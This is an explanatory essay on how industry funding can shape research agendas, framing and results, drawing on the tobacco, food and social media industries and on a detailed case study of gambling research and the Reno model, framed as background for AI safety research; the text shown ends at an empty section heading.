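# Does industry funding shape how AI safety problems are framed and studied?

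## How industry funding can influence research

Companies pay for a large share of scientific research, including research on whether their own products cause harm. Historians, philosophers and public health researchers have studied for decades how this funding influences research, mostly in the tobacco, pharmaceutical and food industries. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence.

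AI safety research aims to find, measure and reduce harm from AI systems. It covers misuse, such as using a model to write malware; harm from everyday products, such as a chatbot that deepens a user's distress; and loss of human control over very capable systems. Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable models. They also run safety teams, pay outside researchers and decide who may examine a model before its release. Findings from the research they fund could lead to regulation of these companies.

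Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, note that technology companies generate and control the data that regulators would need in order to regulate them. A climate scientist, by contrast, can measure carbon dioxide without asking an oil company. Ties between universities and companies are also common in computer science. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched nearly 11,000 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019. Of the papers with only academic authors, 15 to 20% mentioned a company in their acknowledgements. Across all the papers, three included an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. A conflict of interest is a tie that could influence a researcher's judgement, or that a reasonable outsider would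 suspect of doing so. The figures are old, and an acknowledgement need not mean a large grant, but they suggest that machine learning researchers seldom declare conflicts of interest. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes an article on AI regulation with seventeen authors, five of whom had company affiliations that the article did not disclose.

### Four effects

"Influence" can mean several things here, and good evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for another.

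Outcome bias is the tendency of funded studies to reach results or conclusions that suit the funder. Researchers look for it by comparing funded and unfunded studies of the same question. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks*, a review of the tobacco industry's tactics, cites a 2019 meta-analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes. In that analysis, 95.1% of studies without financial conflicts found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of those with tobacco funding. A gap that large leaves little doubt that funding and findings are correlated, but it doesn't explain why. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) reports that meta-analyses in medicine find that sponsored studies favour their sponsors yet score at least as well as independent ones on methodological quality, so poor methods are not the obvious explanation in that field.

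Agenda bias is a tendency of funding to change which questions researchers study, even if every answer is correct. Detecting it requires comparing the topics studied, rather than the answers, with a baseline, ideally what the field would have studied without the money. Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018), in *Coca-Cola – a model of transparency in research partnerships?*, ran the abstracts of 389 articles with Coca-Cola funding through a topic model, an algorithm that groups texts by the words they share. Energy balance, physical activity, diabetes and obesity accounted for more than half. This suggests agenda bias, but the model covered only funded articles, and many nutrition researchers without company money also write about diabetes. A comparison with independent work is more informative, and *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) makes one for platform research.

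Framing is how researchers describe a problem, including what they name as its cause and whom they expect to fix it. Evidence of a funder's influence on framing can come from the wording of papers and from documents that record what the funder wanted. Coca-Cola spent $1.5 million to create the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of academics who presented obesity as an imbalance between calories and exercise. *Science organisations and Coca-Cola's 'war' with the public health community* (Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues, 2018) analysed the company's own proposal for the network, which a consumer group had obtained through a freedom of information request. Coca-Cola staff wrote that the network would "change the conversation" about obesity and act as an "honest broker", and that it should promote practices "effective in terms of both policy and profit". This is unusually direct evidence of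 intent, but showing that the conversation changed would require comparing how people wrote about obesity before and after. A similar framing in gambling is "responsible gambling", an approach that relies mainly on informed choice and self-control by gamblers.

The fourth effect is on who gets data, conference platforms and jobs. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022), an opinion paper, argues that a single company can advance an individual's career, partly because universities treat a grant from Google or Microsoft as a mark of distinction. Evidence for this effect would be a list of everyone who asked a company for data or money, showing who received it and how both groups fared afterwards. Without such lists, researchers rely on partial evidence. For example, Wood, Ruskin and Sacks (2020), in *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical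 Activity and Public Health*, found emails in which a Coca-Cola vice-president discussed with sponsored researchers which topics they should present at the 2012 and 2014 congresses.

### How a company can produce them

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe six main mechanisms and stress that none of them typically involves fraud.

A company can leave its internal research unpublished. Its staff work close to the product and often notice problems early. Exxon had compelling evidence of climate change in the late 1970s, including accurate projections of warming, and chose not to disclose it. Digital products routinely record what their users do, so a technology company may be more likely than most manufacturers to discover harm in its daily work, and non-disclosure agreements keep its scientists from discussing it publicly. Outsiders usually learn of such research from leaks or lawsuits, and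 they cannot tell how much of it exists.

Selective publication is a milder form of influence. Suppose a product causes some harm, and a well-run study has an 80% chance of detecting it. A company that runs ten such studies will on average get two that miss the harm. It can publish those two and withhold the other eight without reporting any false numbers. Medicine's trial registries exist largely to expose such unpublished studies. A company can also publish true findings about benefits and nothing about harms.

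Funding can also influence study design, since researchers must choose what to measure, for how long, and how strict a statistical test to apply. An internal study by Meta, the owner of Facebook, reported benefits to well-being using a lenient threshold of p < 0.1. In a later collaboration on the 2020 US election, Meta and academic researchers found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The p-value was 0.015 before correction for the number of comparisons and 0.076 after it, so the team treated the effect as not significant. It would have been significant under the well-being study's threshold. The correction is good practice, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues object to a pattern across studies of applying a more lenient standard to benefits than to harms.

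Selective funding means supporting outside researchers whose topics and methods tend to suit the company. It has its own discussion below because it is the hardest mechanism for the people involved to recognise.

A company can also fund research into other causes of a harm linked to its product, and tobacco is the classic case. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies and a public relations executive, John W. Hill, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954, after Hill advised that it would be better to support science than to shun it. Under its later name, the Council for Tobacco Research, it funded much research that had little to do with smoking. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that the council preferred to fund research that blamed something other than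 tobacco, and failing that, basic research on cancer. The industry also promoted research on the real link between asbestos and lung cancer.

Accurate research of this kind can mislead even a careful reader. Someone who learns that inactivity explains more of the rise in obesity than they had thought may reasonably lower their estimate of the harm from soft drinks, since less of the rise is left to explain. The error arises because the company chose which research to fund and publicise.

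The last mechanism is access dependence, a researcher's need for data, models or permission that only the studied company can give. It can influence research even without a grant. In the election collaboration, Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the project's independent rapporteur called the arrangement "independence by permission". Access also affects which topics researchers choose. Those who can see what users post, but not how the ranking algorithm works, will tend to study users. Academics who study AI are in a similar position. They can put questions to a public chatbot, but the company keeps the logs of real conversations and the unreleased models.

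Tobacco companies went well beyond this list. A European Environment Agency chapter lists suppressing and criticising research that did not support their position among their strategies, and Abdalla and Abdalla mention threats to take out advertisements against unwelcome studies. The mechanisms therefore apply to AI companies more readily than the accusation of bad faith does, and comparisons between the two industries need some care.

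### Industrial selection

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe how a company can bias a field even when all its researchers are honest. In industrial selection, the company funds researchers whose views or methods already suit it, without asking them to change anything. This requires researchers with differing views, a system that rewards productivity, and a company free to choose whom it funds.

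One historical example is a class of heart drugs. Irregular heartbeats precede most heart attacks, so in the 1970s some cardiologists hoped that drugs to suppress the irregularity would save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was wary and tested drugs by counting deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the quick method. They also convened a conference on how the US regulator should evaluate such drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Researchers with other views attended but were not given a platform, and the quick method gradually became the default, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of patients, possibly hundreds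 of thousands.

In a hypothetical field of 100 honest researchers who study harm from a product, 50 study how users behave and 50 study how the company designs the product. The company funds 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. Researchers with funding publish two papers a year, and those without it publish one. The first group therefore publishes 90 papers a year and the second publishes 60.

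| | Study users | Study product design |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 50 | 50 |
| With company funding | 40 | 10 |
| Papers from researchers with funding | 80 | 20 |
| Papers from researchers without | 10 | 40 |
| All papers in a year | 90 | 60 |

The company's funding raised the number of papers from 50 on each side to 90 on one and 60 on the other, though nobody changed a finding, a method or an opinion.

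Research on product design also grew, from 50 papers to 60, and the company could truthfully say that its money had increased it. Whether the field is worse off depends on how people use the literature. A reader who judges every paper on its merits has lost nothing, but an official who asks what most of the research is about will learn that it is about users, and may conclude that users should solve the problem.

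The result is sensitive to the assumption that funding doubles output. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (2023) cites a finding that academics with industry funding publish more. But Hagendorff and Meding note that researchers who are already successful attract more industry partners, so part of that difference probably existed before the funding. If funding raises output by only 50%, the split is 70 papers to 55.

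### Selection or persuasion

Suppose an investigator who doesn't know this history surveys the same 100 people. Of the 50 with company money, 80% study users, compared with 20% of the 50 without it. The company changed nobody's interests in this example, but the gap looks like strong evidence that it did. The results would be the same if all 100 had started out undecided and the money had influenced their choices. The main difficulty in interpreting almost any correlation between funding and research is that funders pick people who already hold certain interests.

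Timing can help show whether funding changed a researcher's views. Holman and Bruner point out that Morganroth recommended the same methods in 1978, before working with industry, as in 1986. Winkle's case is more instructive because industry funding did not stop him from changing his mind. He began as an enthusiast with industry funding, then identified a potential for deadly side effects and took up more rigorous tests, and the companies cancelled his contracts.

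Two careers are weak evidence, though, and persuasion does happen. Hagendorff and Meding cite research on physicians who believe small gifts don't affect their decisions, even though the effect is measurable. The order of events also can't always distinguish selection from persuasion. A young researcher who expects to need industry money may pick a fundable topic before applying. This would look like selection in the data, even though the prospect of money influenced the choice. Better evidence would come from following researchers from before their first grant and comparing them with similar applicants the company rejected. Awarding grants by lottery would provide even stronger evidence.

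However, it may not matter much for the state of the field which process was at work, because established researchers train the next generation. In the worked example, imagine that newcomers take up the two topics in proportion to the papers already appearing, and that the company keeps funding 80% of those who study users and 20% of those who study design. The next hundred researchers then split 60 to 40 and publish 108 papers on users and 48 on design. Of the papers published by the hundred after them, 77% are on users. Productive researchers also become editors and peer reviewers, and they bring their sense of what a good study looks like to those roles.

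Holman and Bruner tested a version of this in a computer simulation. Twenty simulated researchers chose between two treatments, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.45, and updated their beliefs based on their own and their colleagues' results. Some used methods that tended to overrate the worse treatment, and newcomers copied the methods of productive colleagues. A company then funded extra trials by researchers whose methods favored the worse treatment. Even modest funding made the group significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment. When everyone used the same method, the company had no one to select and the effect disappeared. Because the simulated researchers could not be persuaded, the result shows that selection can be enough to mislead a field, though not that it has misled any real one.

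Public money does not automatically correct the tilt. If an agency rewards merit by giving everyone in the original hundred who publishes two papers a year the means to publish a third, it will pick 40 people who study users and 10 who study design. The totals become 130 papers on users and 70 on design. In the simulation, too, merit-based public grants made matters worse, while grants that disregarded industry-funded output made them better. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that a real agency could tell which output to disregard, because researchers disclose their funding so poorly. They also object that no company knows in advance which scientists will produce welcome results. In their own model, the company has to learn this from experience, but it still pulls the field towards the wrong conclusion, and does so more easily when the field is more diverse. Adding a second funder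 that handed out grants at random counteracted the effect.

A trial that counted deaths eventually corrected the mistake in the heart drug case. Many of the researchers who led the trial had industry funding.

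## Gambling research and individual responsibility

Over the past forty years, many governments have legalised or expanded commercial gambling. This brought in tax revenue and jobs, but some citizens lost savings, homes or families. Researchers who study these losses have often depended on gambling companies for money, data or both. Gambling is a useful case because researchers have described this dependence at length in interviews, and because the companies have put their own account of the harm on record. Most of the evidence here is testimony and documents. Researchers have also compared funded and unfunded gambling studies statistically, but they disagree about what the comparisons show.

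### Who paid for the research

In the United States, the National Center for Responsible Gaming (NCRG) collected donations from gambling companies and others and passed them to researchers. By 2013 it reported commitments of more than $22 million, according to *Fair Game* (Cassidy, Loussouarn and Pisac, 2013), a report by three Goldsmiths anthropologists. The NCRG said its purpose was to fund research on pathological gambling, youth gambling and effective treatment. Adams, whom the report cites, lists the NCRG as an example of "structural decoupling", in which a separate organisation stands between donors and scientists. This separation can keep a donor from interfering in a study, but the range of topics stays narrow if the organisation exists to study people with gambling problems.

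Before Britain made its gambling levy compulsory, operators gave voluntarily to the Responsible Gambling Trust, a charity that later became GambleAware. For the year to March 2014, the trust planned to distribute about £5.3 million, with 84% for treatment and 10%, or roughly £530,000, for research. A single grant from the Medical Research Council, a public funder, could reach £1.6 million. The trust still had influence out of proportion to its budget. British academics believed that public research councils were reluctant to fund gambling projects, partly because the councils expected the trust to pay.

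The trust both raised the money and handed it out. An advisory board helped shape its research strategy, and the Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, endorsed it. An earlier arrangement had kept fundraising, distribution and the research agenda apart, but it collapsed in 2012. Neil Goulden, the trust's chairman, had worked for the gambling companies Ladbrokes and Gala Coral and also chaired the bookmakers' trade association. In 2013 he wrote that there was "very clear evidence" that problem gambling is about the individual and not about any specific product. He had thus publicly taken a side on one of the main questions the trust might have funded research on. Of the 27 people who discussed the trust with Cassidy and colleagues, 18 had serious doubts about its independence. Eleven researchers said they would not consider applying to it, some because of the conflict of interest and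 others because the grants were too small. *Gambling industry copies Big Tobacco's playbook to downplay harms and avoid regulation* (2025), by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, points out that the industry went on funding the charity under its new name.

Australian governments fund much of the country's gambling research. GREO's *Systems of funding for gambling research*, a review of how different countries pay for such work, describes a federally funded research centre and a partnership between the federal government and all eight state and territory regulators. Pooling money lets small jurisdictions take part in projects they could not afford alone. But these governments also tax gambling, which supplied on average 10% of state and territory tax revenue, and 17% in the Northern Territory. A finding that led people to gamble less would therefore reduce the funder's revenue too. The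 industry also supported some academics directly. In *Fair game*, an article in *International Gambling Studies* about the Goldsmiths report, Cassidy (2014) notes that industry support for large projects by prominent academics, including the journal's editor-in-chief, had drawn critical press coverage.

Gambling operators kept the records of who bet, on what and how much, no matter who funded the research. A public grant did not give researchers the right to see those records.

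### The Reno model

In *A science-based framework for responsible gambling*, Blaszczynski, Ladouceur and Shaffer (2004) proposed the Reno model, which influenced gambling research and policy for more than a decade. They wanted industry, governments, health services and community groups to work together to reduce gambling-related harm.

Bet Buddy, a software supplier, summarises the Reno Model's two main premises for gambling operators in its blog post *The Reno Model and Informed Player Choice* (2013). The first is that the ultimate decision to gamble belongs to the individual, and the second is that people must have the opportunity to be informed to make that decision properly. Blaszczynski and colleagues also cautioned against unjustified intrusion on gamblers.

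These premises lead to a division of duties. Governments have the final responsibility for laws and regulation that protect consumers. Operators inform their customers and run responsible gambling programmes. Gamblers decide whether to play and how much to spend. Researchers test whether the programmes work, so that governments can choose measures based on evidence rather than moral disapproval. In a follow-up paper, *Responsible Gambling*, Blaszczynski, Collins and colleagues (2011) criticised many existing programmes for relying on general impressions in the absence of data, and set out minimum requirements.

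In practice, responsible gambling has mostly meant warnings, information about risk, spending limits that gamblers set for themselves, and treatment. Another common measure is self-exclusion, in which a gambler asks a venue or website to turn them away. *Extending the RENO Model* (Shaffer, Ladouceur and colleagues, 2016) later applied the model's principles to clinical work.

Much of this is reasonable. People misjudge odds, some want help to stop, and a government that licenses casinos has presumably accepted that adults may choose to visit them. Critics mostly object to the model's emphasis. In *Critiquing the Reno Model I-IV International Influence on Regulators and Governments (2004–2015)*, Hancock and Smith (2017) follow the model through four influential journal articles and argue that its focus on personal control, and on the minority with clinical symptoms, gave governments a justification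 for weak regulation. In *The Gambling Establishment and the Exercise of Power*, Orford (2017) agrees that the model suited governments, and adds that academics were complicit in an apparent consensus that suppressed debate for years.

Industry money was probably not the only reason the model did well. Reith (2022) connects the language of the responsible consumer with a wider political change, in which states began to encourage gambling and large parts of the population took it up. Politicians who already believed in informed choice might have welcomed the model even if no company had paid for a study. The available documents don't show how much difference the money made.

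### From framing to agenda

A public health approach looks at harm across the whole population and acts on the product and its surroundings. A government might slow down gambling machines, limit the number of venues, restrict advertising or change the price of play, meaning the share of stakes that the operator keeps on average. In a table submitted to the parliament of Victoria, the Australian researcher Livingstone contrasts this regulation of systems, products and environments with "responsible consumption", which regulates individual behaviour.

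Defenders of the Reno model reject the contrast. They regard the model as one narrow, tactical public health strategy among many. In principle they are right, since a country can print warnings and also slow its machines. Some measures, such as pre-commitment, combine the two approaches by having gamblers set a limit before they start, which the system then enforces. Casinos in New South Wales and Victoria must now offer this, according to The Conversation's *The 'responsible gambling' mantra does nothing to prevent harm*. But research money is limited, and how a field describes the harm affects which studies it runs.

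Suppose 1,000 people regularly play the same fast machine, and 50 of them lose more than they can afford. A researcher who thinks of the harm as a disorder compares the 50 with the other 950 and finds that the 50 are more impulsive and more often depressed. The next steps are a screening questionnaire, a targeted warning and a trial of therapy. Even a well-run study of this kind cannot identify speed as a cause, because everyone played at the same speed.

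Another researcher gives 1,000 similar people a slower machine, and only 20 of them come to harm, so the slower machine would have prevented 30 of the 50 cases. Both researchers can be correct, since fast machines may do the most harm to impulsive people. But if nearly everyone in the field compares gamblers with one another, they will produce hardly any evidence against the fast machine. An official could then truthfully say that research has not shown it to be dangerous.

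The British government similarly wanted unequivocal evidence that a particular product or law caused problem gambling before it would change policy. Campaigners were worried about fixed-odds betting terminals, the electronic gambling machines in betting shops. The government's main source was a national survey that counted people with gambling problems. Between 2007 and 2010 the survey recorded a rise of about 50%, to 0.9% of adults, though the true rise could have been anywhere between 16% and 100%. A parliamentary committee accepted that a rise was likely but saw "no hard evidence" that the Gambling Act 2005 had caused it. The survey could hardly have supplied that evidence, because it only counted people with problems and did not vary what they played. One interviewee in *Fair Game* complained that people quoted the result as 1% when they could have said 450,000 people.

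Gary Banks, who chaired Australia's Productivity Commission, observed that the gambling industry had protested little about the lack of evidence for measures that turned out to be ineffective, but insisted on high standards of proof for measures that promised to work. One major industry group suggested that no government should introduce a measure if the chance of error was above one in a thousand.

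### A slogan and its tests

Four big British bookmakers, Paddy Power, Coral, Ladbrokes and William Hill, set up the Senet Group in 2014 in response to public unease about gambling and how companies advertised it. Its main activity was a campaign with the slogan "When the Fun Stops, Stop", which about 40% of British gambling companies displayed by 2018. In *When the Fun Stops, Stop*, van Schalkwyk, Maani and colleagues (2021) collected the group's websites, advertisements, radio interviews and submissions to government, along with press coverage. Two of the researchers independently coded how the group described the problem, its causes, the people involved and the remedy.

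The group said that millions of people gamble safely for fun while a small, vulnerable minority lose control. Its chair told the BBC about wanting to meet people who had lost their homes, to learn whether the industry had done something to cause it, and concluding that it hadn't. The group's proposed remedies were information, self-control and voluntary action by companies. The researchers found nothing in the campaign about suicide, homelessness or domestic violence, or about some products being riskier than others. The word "FUN" was in larger type than "STOP", even after the group adjusted the sizes in 2015. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues also cite Schüll, who noticed in a study of machine gambling in Las Vegas that the industry maintains most customers are not at risk, yet advises all of them to manage their risk.

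The Senet Group said the campaign had helped over a third of regular gamblers to control their gambling. Its evidence came from online surveys of about 2,000 adults, which measured whether people recognised the slogan and whether they said it had prompted them to gamble more responsibly. People may credit a slogan with a decision they would have made anyway, and the surveys could not rule this out. In 2018 the Advertising Standards Authority rejected the group's claim that the campaign reduced harm.

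Van Schalkwyk and colleagues summarise two experiments that tested the message's effect on betting itself. The first, an incentivised survey of football fans who had bet online, found that the message had little or no effect on how much they bet. The second used larger samples, higher stakes and more realistic tasks, and compared people who saw the message with people who saw none. The yellow version of the message either had no beneficial effect or led people to bet a larger share of their money.

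A betting experiment can't show whether seeing a slogan for years persuades someone to seek help. It does test whether the message makes people bet less, and the group's surveys provide no equally good evidence that the message works. The result is more damaging to the companies than to the Reno model, because Blaszczynski and colleagues had asked for programmes with scientific support. The analysis of the campaign also doesn't show what effect the campaign's framing had on researchers or policymakers, as van Schalkwyk and colleagues acknowledge.

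### What researchers said about their work

The interviews for *Fair Game* provide more direct evidence about research. Cassidy and colleagues, funded by the European Research Council, invited 143 people and interviewed 109 of them: 49 researchers, 35 people from the industry, and 25 treatment providers, regulators and policymakers. Most worked in Britain.

The researchers talked more about the choice of questions than about interference with results. An Australian academic was less concerned that funders meddled with findings than that "they set the questions". Funders tended to call for proposals on ways to reduce harm or help problem gamblers, which left little room to study how the industry works. A researcher in Macau thought it would be fairly easy to get money to survey 3,000 visitors about the casinos' facilities, but really difficult to get it for qualitative research.

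Choice of topic could also decide whom early-career researchers worked with. A researcher with six years' experience in continental Europe said that newcomers need a senior partner with a record of winning grants, and that such a person probably studies only problem gambling. The researcher added that these partners "may be completely genuine and their research may be excellent". This resembles the industrial selection that Holman and Bruner describe, as experienced by someone who doesn't get the funding. Others gave up, including a British researcher who had seen the industry attack someone else and left a study unfinished for fear of the same, although no one had told them not to publish.

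Peter Collins ran a gambling research centre at the University of Salford that received £100,000 a year from casino companies. He said in 2007 that the companies paid because they were sympathetic to views he held anyway. If that is accurate, the companies selected a researcher who already held those views, and their money enlarged his centre without changing his views.

Several interviewees reported no pressure. One British academic said that in 13 years of research the gambling industry had interfered less than any other commissioner. Yet 40 researchers said that taking money directly from the industry could be expected to influence research outcomes. One thought the money would affect most people's work but not his own. These accounts are compatible, because a researcher whose interests already suit the funder is unlikely to notice any pressure.

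The numbers do not measure how common these experiences are, because a focus group suggested possible interviewees and the team deliberately sought out some people who had left the field. The team also did not compare the field with another discipline, and academics in many subjects complain about cliques, cautious referees and a shortage of grants.

The focus on problem gamblers had causes besides industry money. One interviewee recalled having "exploited problem gambling to the hilt" in the early days to get politicians' attention. And 56% of the editorial board members of the two leading gambling journals had a background in psychology, psychiatry or medicine. People with that training might well study individual gamblers whoever paid them. *Fair Game* makes a good case that money reinforced the focus, but it can't separate the effect of money from the effects of these other causes.

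### Who gets the data

Like the technology companies, gambling operators learn a great deal about their customers by recording individual play and comparing different versions of a product. Academics who lack these records have to build imitation casinos or ask people to remember what they spent.

The main argument for working with the industry is that it gives researchers access to gamblers in real settings. One experienced British researcher said that companies deal with hundreds of thousands or even millions of gamblers in a real environment, while academics often work in artificial settings with self-reports that may be untrue. People in a laboratory may also care less about money they didn't earn. The Reno model depends on cooperation between researchers and operators, and *International Gambling Studies* told contributors that its editors accept such support as "often essential" to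 research. Some researchers who took industry money had mixed feelings but thought the alternative was no research at all. An American academic said that a good contract could protect independence, and that her group signed only contracts that gave the funder no say over what the group published or when.

Such a contract protects a study that goes ahead, but critics are also concerned about studies that never start because operators ignore or refuse most requests for access. A psychologist who tried to borrow a gambling machine for a laboratory received months of encouragement before the discussions stopped. In south-eastern Europe, a researcher wanted to give casino employees a questionnaire, but the operator insisted on distributing it itself. Only 10 of the 50 questionnaires came back, with the open questions blank.

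Economists found it easier to get data from operators. One of them explained that economists study the typical gambler and tend to favour consumer choice, whereas psychologists usually recommend some restriction. Operators could therefore favour convenient research without funding it, by controlling access to their data. They could also dismiss studies that went ahead without that data. An industry interviewee said the routine was to object that the research came from another country or that the sample was too small, or to find an existing study with the opposite result.

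The critics accept that good research needs the industry's data, but not that it needs the industry's money or that companies should choose who sees the data. An article for the World Economic Forum (2014) blames the "partnership model" of gambling research for a weak body of knowledge, unevenly influenced by industry interests. Cassidy and colleagues want regulators to make access to data a condition of an operator's licence, and research councils to distribute the money from a compulsory levy. Hancock and Smith, in *Replacing the Reno Model with a Robust Public Health Approach*, call for independent research as well as a duty of care on operators.

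A licence condition would remove much of the practical case for partnership, but it depends on the government wanting the research done. In Macau, casinos pay 1.6% of their gross revenue to a foundation that funds research, among other things, and some researchers there say that grants are easy to get. Yet academics at public universities may enter a casino only on certain public holidays or with special permission.

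### Two kinds of disclosure

The responsible gambling approach relies heavily on informing gamblers about risks, but gambling researchers did much less to disclose to readers who paid for their work. Cassidy cites a survey by Babor and Miller of 30 randomly selected papers from the NCRG's own library. Only one named the NCRG in a conflict-of-interest statement, and fewer than half mentioned its funding in the acknowledgements or a footnote.

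Journals did little to correct this. *International Gambling Studies* asked contributors about funding and conflicts when they submitted a paper, but Cassidy found no declarations of interest in the articles of its then-current issue. The journal *Addiction* had adopted a form that covered the previous three years and required authors with no conflict to say so.

Warnings on gambling machines and funding statements in papers both leave it to the reader to act on the information, without changing the machine's speed or the study's research question. A reader who learns that casinos paid for a trial of therapy can treat its conclusions with more caution, but won't learn from the funding statement that nobody tested a slower machine. Funding statements are still necessary for finding outcome bias, because without them nobody can reliably tell which papers the industry funded.

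## The dispute over bias in gambling research

Critics of industry funding in gambling research had interviews, documents and parallels with tobacco, but hardly any statistics. Ladouceur, Shaffer and colleagues (2018) tried to provide some in *Responsible Gambling Research and Industry Funding Biases*. Three of the four had written the original Reno model, and they thought anyone who claims that industry money distorts research should have to show the distortion. They compared studies with different funding sources and found no significant difference. A larger comparison the following year found no difference in results either. These are the main statistical findings in the dispute, but they address a narrower question than the one people were arguing about.

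### What the comparisons measured

The 2018 comparison covered 29 studies from an earlier review of responsible gambling measures. The reviewers had started with 2,548 articles and kept only studies of real gamblers in real gambling settings that had a comparison group, repeated measurements or a measurement scale. Ladouceur and colleagues looked for links between funding source and eight study characteristics, including the type of measure tested, the use of a comparison group and the year of publication.

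With 29 studies, the team could have detected only a very large difference. Suppose 10 of the studies had industry money, and 8 of those 10 lacked a comparison group, against 6 of the other 19. That gap, 80% to 32%, would worry most readers, and an exact test gives it a p-value of 0.02. But because the team ran many tests, it set its significance threshold at 0.0025, so even this gap would not have been significant.

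The choice of studies also made it harder to find a difference between funding sources. If industry money had produced a lot of weak studies, the earlier review would already have excluded many of them. The team also classed the NCRG, which passes on casino companies' donations, with non-profit organisations and research centres rather than with the industry. Ladouceur and colleagues warned readers not to treat their result as proof that funding has no effect.

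*Gambling Research and Industry Funding* (Collins, Shaffer and colleagues, 2019) summarises a larger comparison by a team that included some of the same researchers. The team collected 1,731 gambling studies from 2008 to 2018, kept the 720 that were quantitative and had a clear hypothesis, and recorded whether each study confirmed, partly confirmed or rejected that hypothesis. Industry-funded studies were no more likely than other studies to do any of the three, but they were more likely to include a conflict-of-interest statement.

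This sample is big enough to be informative, but a confirmed hypothesis doesn't necessarily favor the funder. Imagine 100 industry-funded studies predicting that a warning will reduce betting, and 100 independent studies predicting that a feature of gambling machines will increase losses. If 60 in each group confirm their hypothesis, the comparison shows no difference, even though the industry-funded findings suit the industry and the independent ones don't. The e-cigarette meta-analysis avoided this problem because its reviewers recorded whether each study had found harm.

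Louderback, Gainsbury and colleagues (2022), in *Open Science Practices in Gambling Research Publications (2016–2019)*, examined a random sample of 500 studies and found that the 30 with direct industry funding used open-science practices more often than the others. Of those 30, 70% used at least one such practice, such as sharing data or making the paper free to read, compared with 60% of government-funded studies and 49% of the rest. Five of the 30 (17%) reported a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs, compared with 4% and 7% in the other two groups.

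The team had not planned this analysis, and 30 studies is a small sample. Free access also accounts for much of the gap, and companies may want papers they can share without a paywall. Louderback and colleagues suggest another explanation, that researchers who take industry money work more carefully because they expect criticism. That seems plausible, but only one of the 30 studies had registered its plan in advance, the practice that would most limit researchers' freedom to look for a convenient result.

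### Who declared what

All these comparisons depend on knowing who paid for a study, and gambling researchers often don't tell their readers. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* (McAuliffe, Edson and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 78 articles on tools and rules meant to make gambling products safer. The industry had directly funded 26.9% of the articles and government agencies 39.7%, while 25.6% gave too little information to tell. Almost half (48.7%) had no conflict-of-interest statement. Only two articles listed all the funding their authors had received in the previous five years.

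Louderback and colleagues found conflict-of-interest statements in 77.8% of their sample, which was broader and mostly more recent. But only 13.2% of the studies had a statement about past funding for at least one author. Poor disclosure weakens comparisons between studies with and without industry funding, because a paper with undeclared casino money can end up in the group without it, making the two groups look more alike than they are.

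Six lotteries and gambling organisations paid for the 720-study comparison. The researchers disclosed all six but said they did not consider the money a conflict of interest. GREO points out this funding and advises caution, since both comparisons looked only for particular kinds of methodological bias.

The researchers have extensive personal ties to the gambling industry. In the paper by Collins and colleagues, Ladouceur discloses ties to lotteries in five countries, Blaszczynski to the machine manufacturer Aristocrat and the bookmaker Sportsbet, and Howard Shaffer to the betting company DraftKings. McAuliffe, Louderback and several of their co-authors worked at the Division on Addiction, a research centre at a Harvard teaching hospital. According to the same disclosures, Shaffer or the centre had received money from the NCRG and the online gambling company bwin.party.

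These ties are a reason to want an independent comparison, but they don't refute the findings. The weaknesses described above would be just as serious if a public research council had funded the research. Some of the work would be easy to check because Louderback and colleagues and McAuliffe and colleagues published their data. Anyone who disagrees with how they classified a funder can change the classification and rerun the analysis.

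### Questions missing from both groups

Even a perfect comparison of results would mainly test for outcome bias, because it can include only studies that were run. If neither funded nor independent researchers have examined the price of play, the comparison would show no difference between them on that topic, and both groups may be equally rigorous about everything else.

There is little evidence on how topics vary with the funder. Ladouceur and colleagues included the type of responsible gambling measure among their eight characteristics, but they had only 29 studies. McAuliffe and colleagues made a somewhat better comparison by sorting 86 studies, from their 78 articles, into those that tested features built into a product, tools that gamblers can choose to use, and regulations. The mix did not differ significantly between studies with and without industry funding (p = 0.43).

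However, their categories don't match the ones in the dispute. Of the 53 studies of built-in features, 41 tested pop-up messages, which count as built in because the gambler can't turn them off. Critics of responsible gambling would group pop-ups with other warnings, but this comparison puts them in the same category as lower maximum bets. Only four studies tested regulations, too few to show much about who funds such research.

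Still, the list of studies does not fully fit the critics' account, because researchers had studied the machines. Blaszczynski himself led research on their design in 2005. McAuliffe and colleagues also describe an experiment in Australian venues that varied the speed of the reels, the maximum bet and the banknotes a machine would accept. Capping bets at $1 instead of $10 reduced the number of bets and the losses, but changing the speed or the banknotes did not reduce gambling. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that slower machines may help less than their supporters hope.

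Researchers need a standard from outside a field to find what the whole field has missed. One such standard is the set of questions that people study elsewhere. King's College London's *Identifying research priorities on gambling related harms* lists the cost of gambling to public services as a gap, although researchers in Australia and New Zealand had studied it. It also finds too few studies that follow gamblers over many years. Industry funding may have contributed to these gaps, but long studies are expensive and hard to organise in any field.

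*Industry interests in gambling research* (Cowlishaw and Thomas, 2018) reports that 19 of 24 projects in Britain went to contract research organisations or think tanks. The advisory body that set priorities for large programmes included people who had benefited from industry funding. Collins and colleagues, who defend such funding, point out that accountancy firms and commercial research companies don't need the ethics approval that universities require. This evidence shows that people with industry ties helped to choose the questions, but not that the 19 projects reached wrong answers.

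### Whether to refuse industry money

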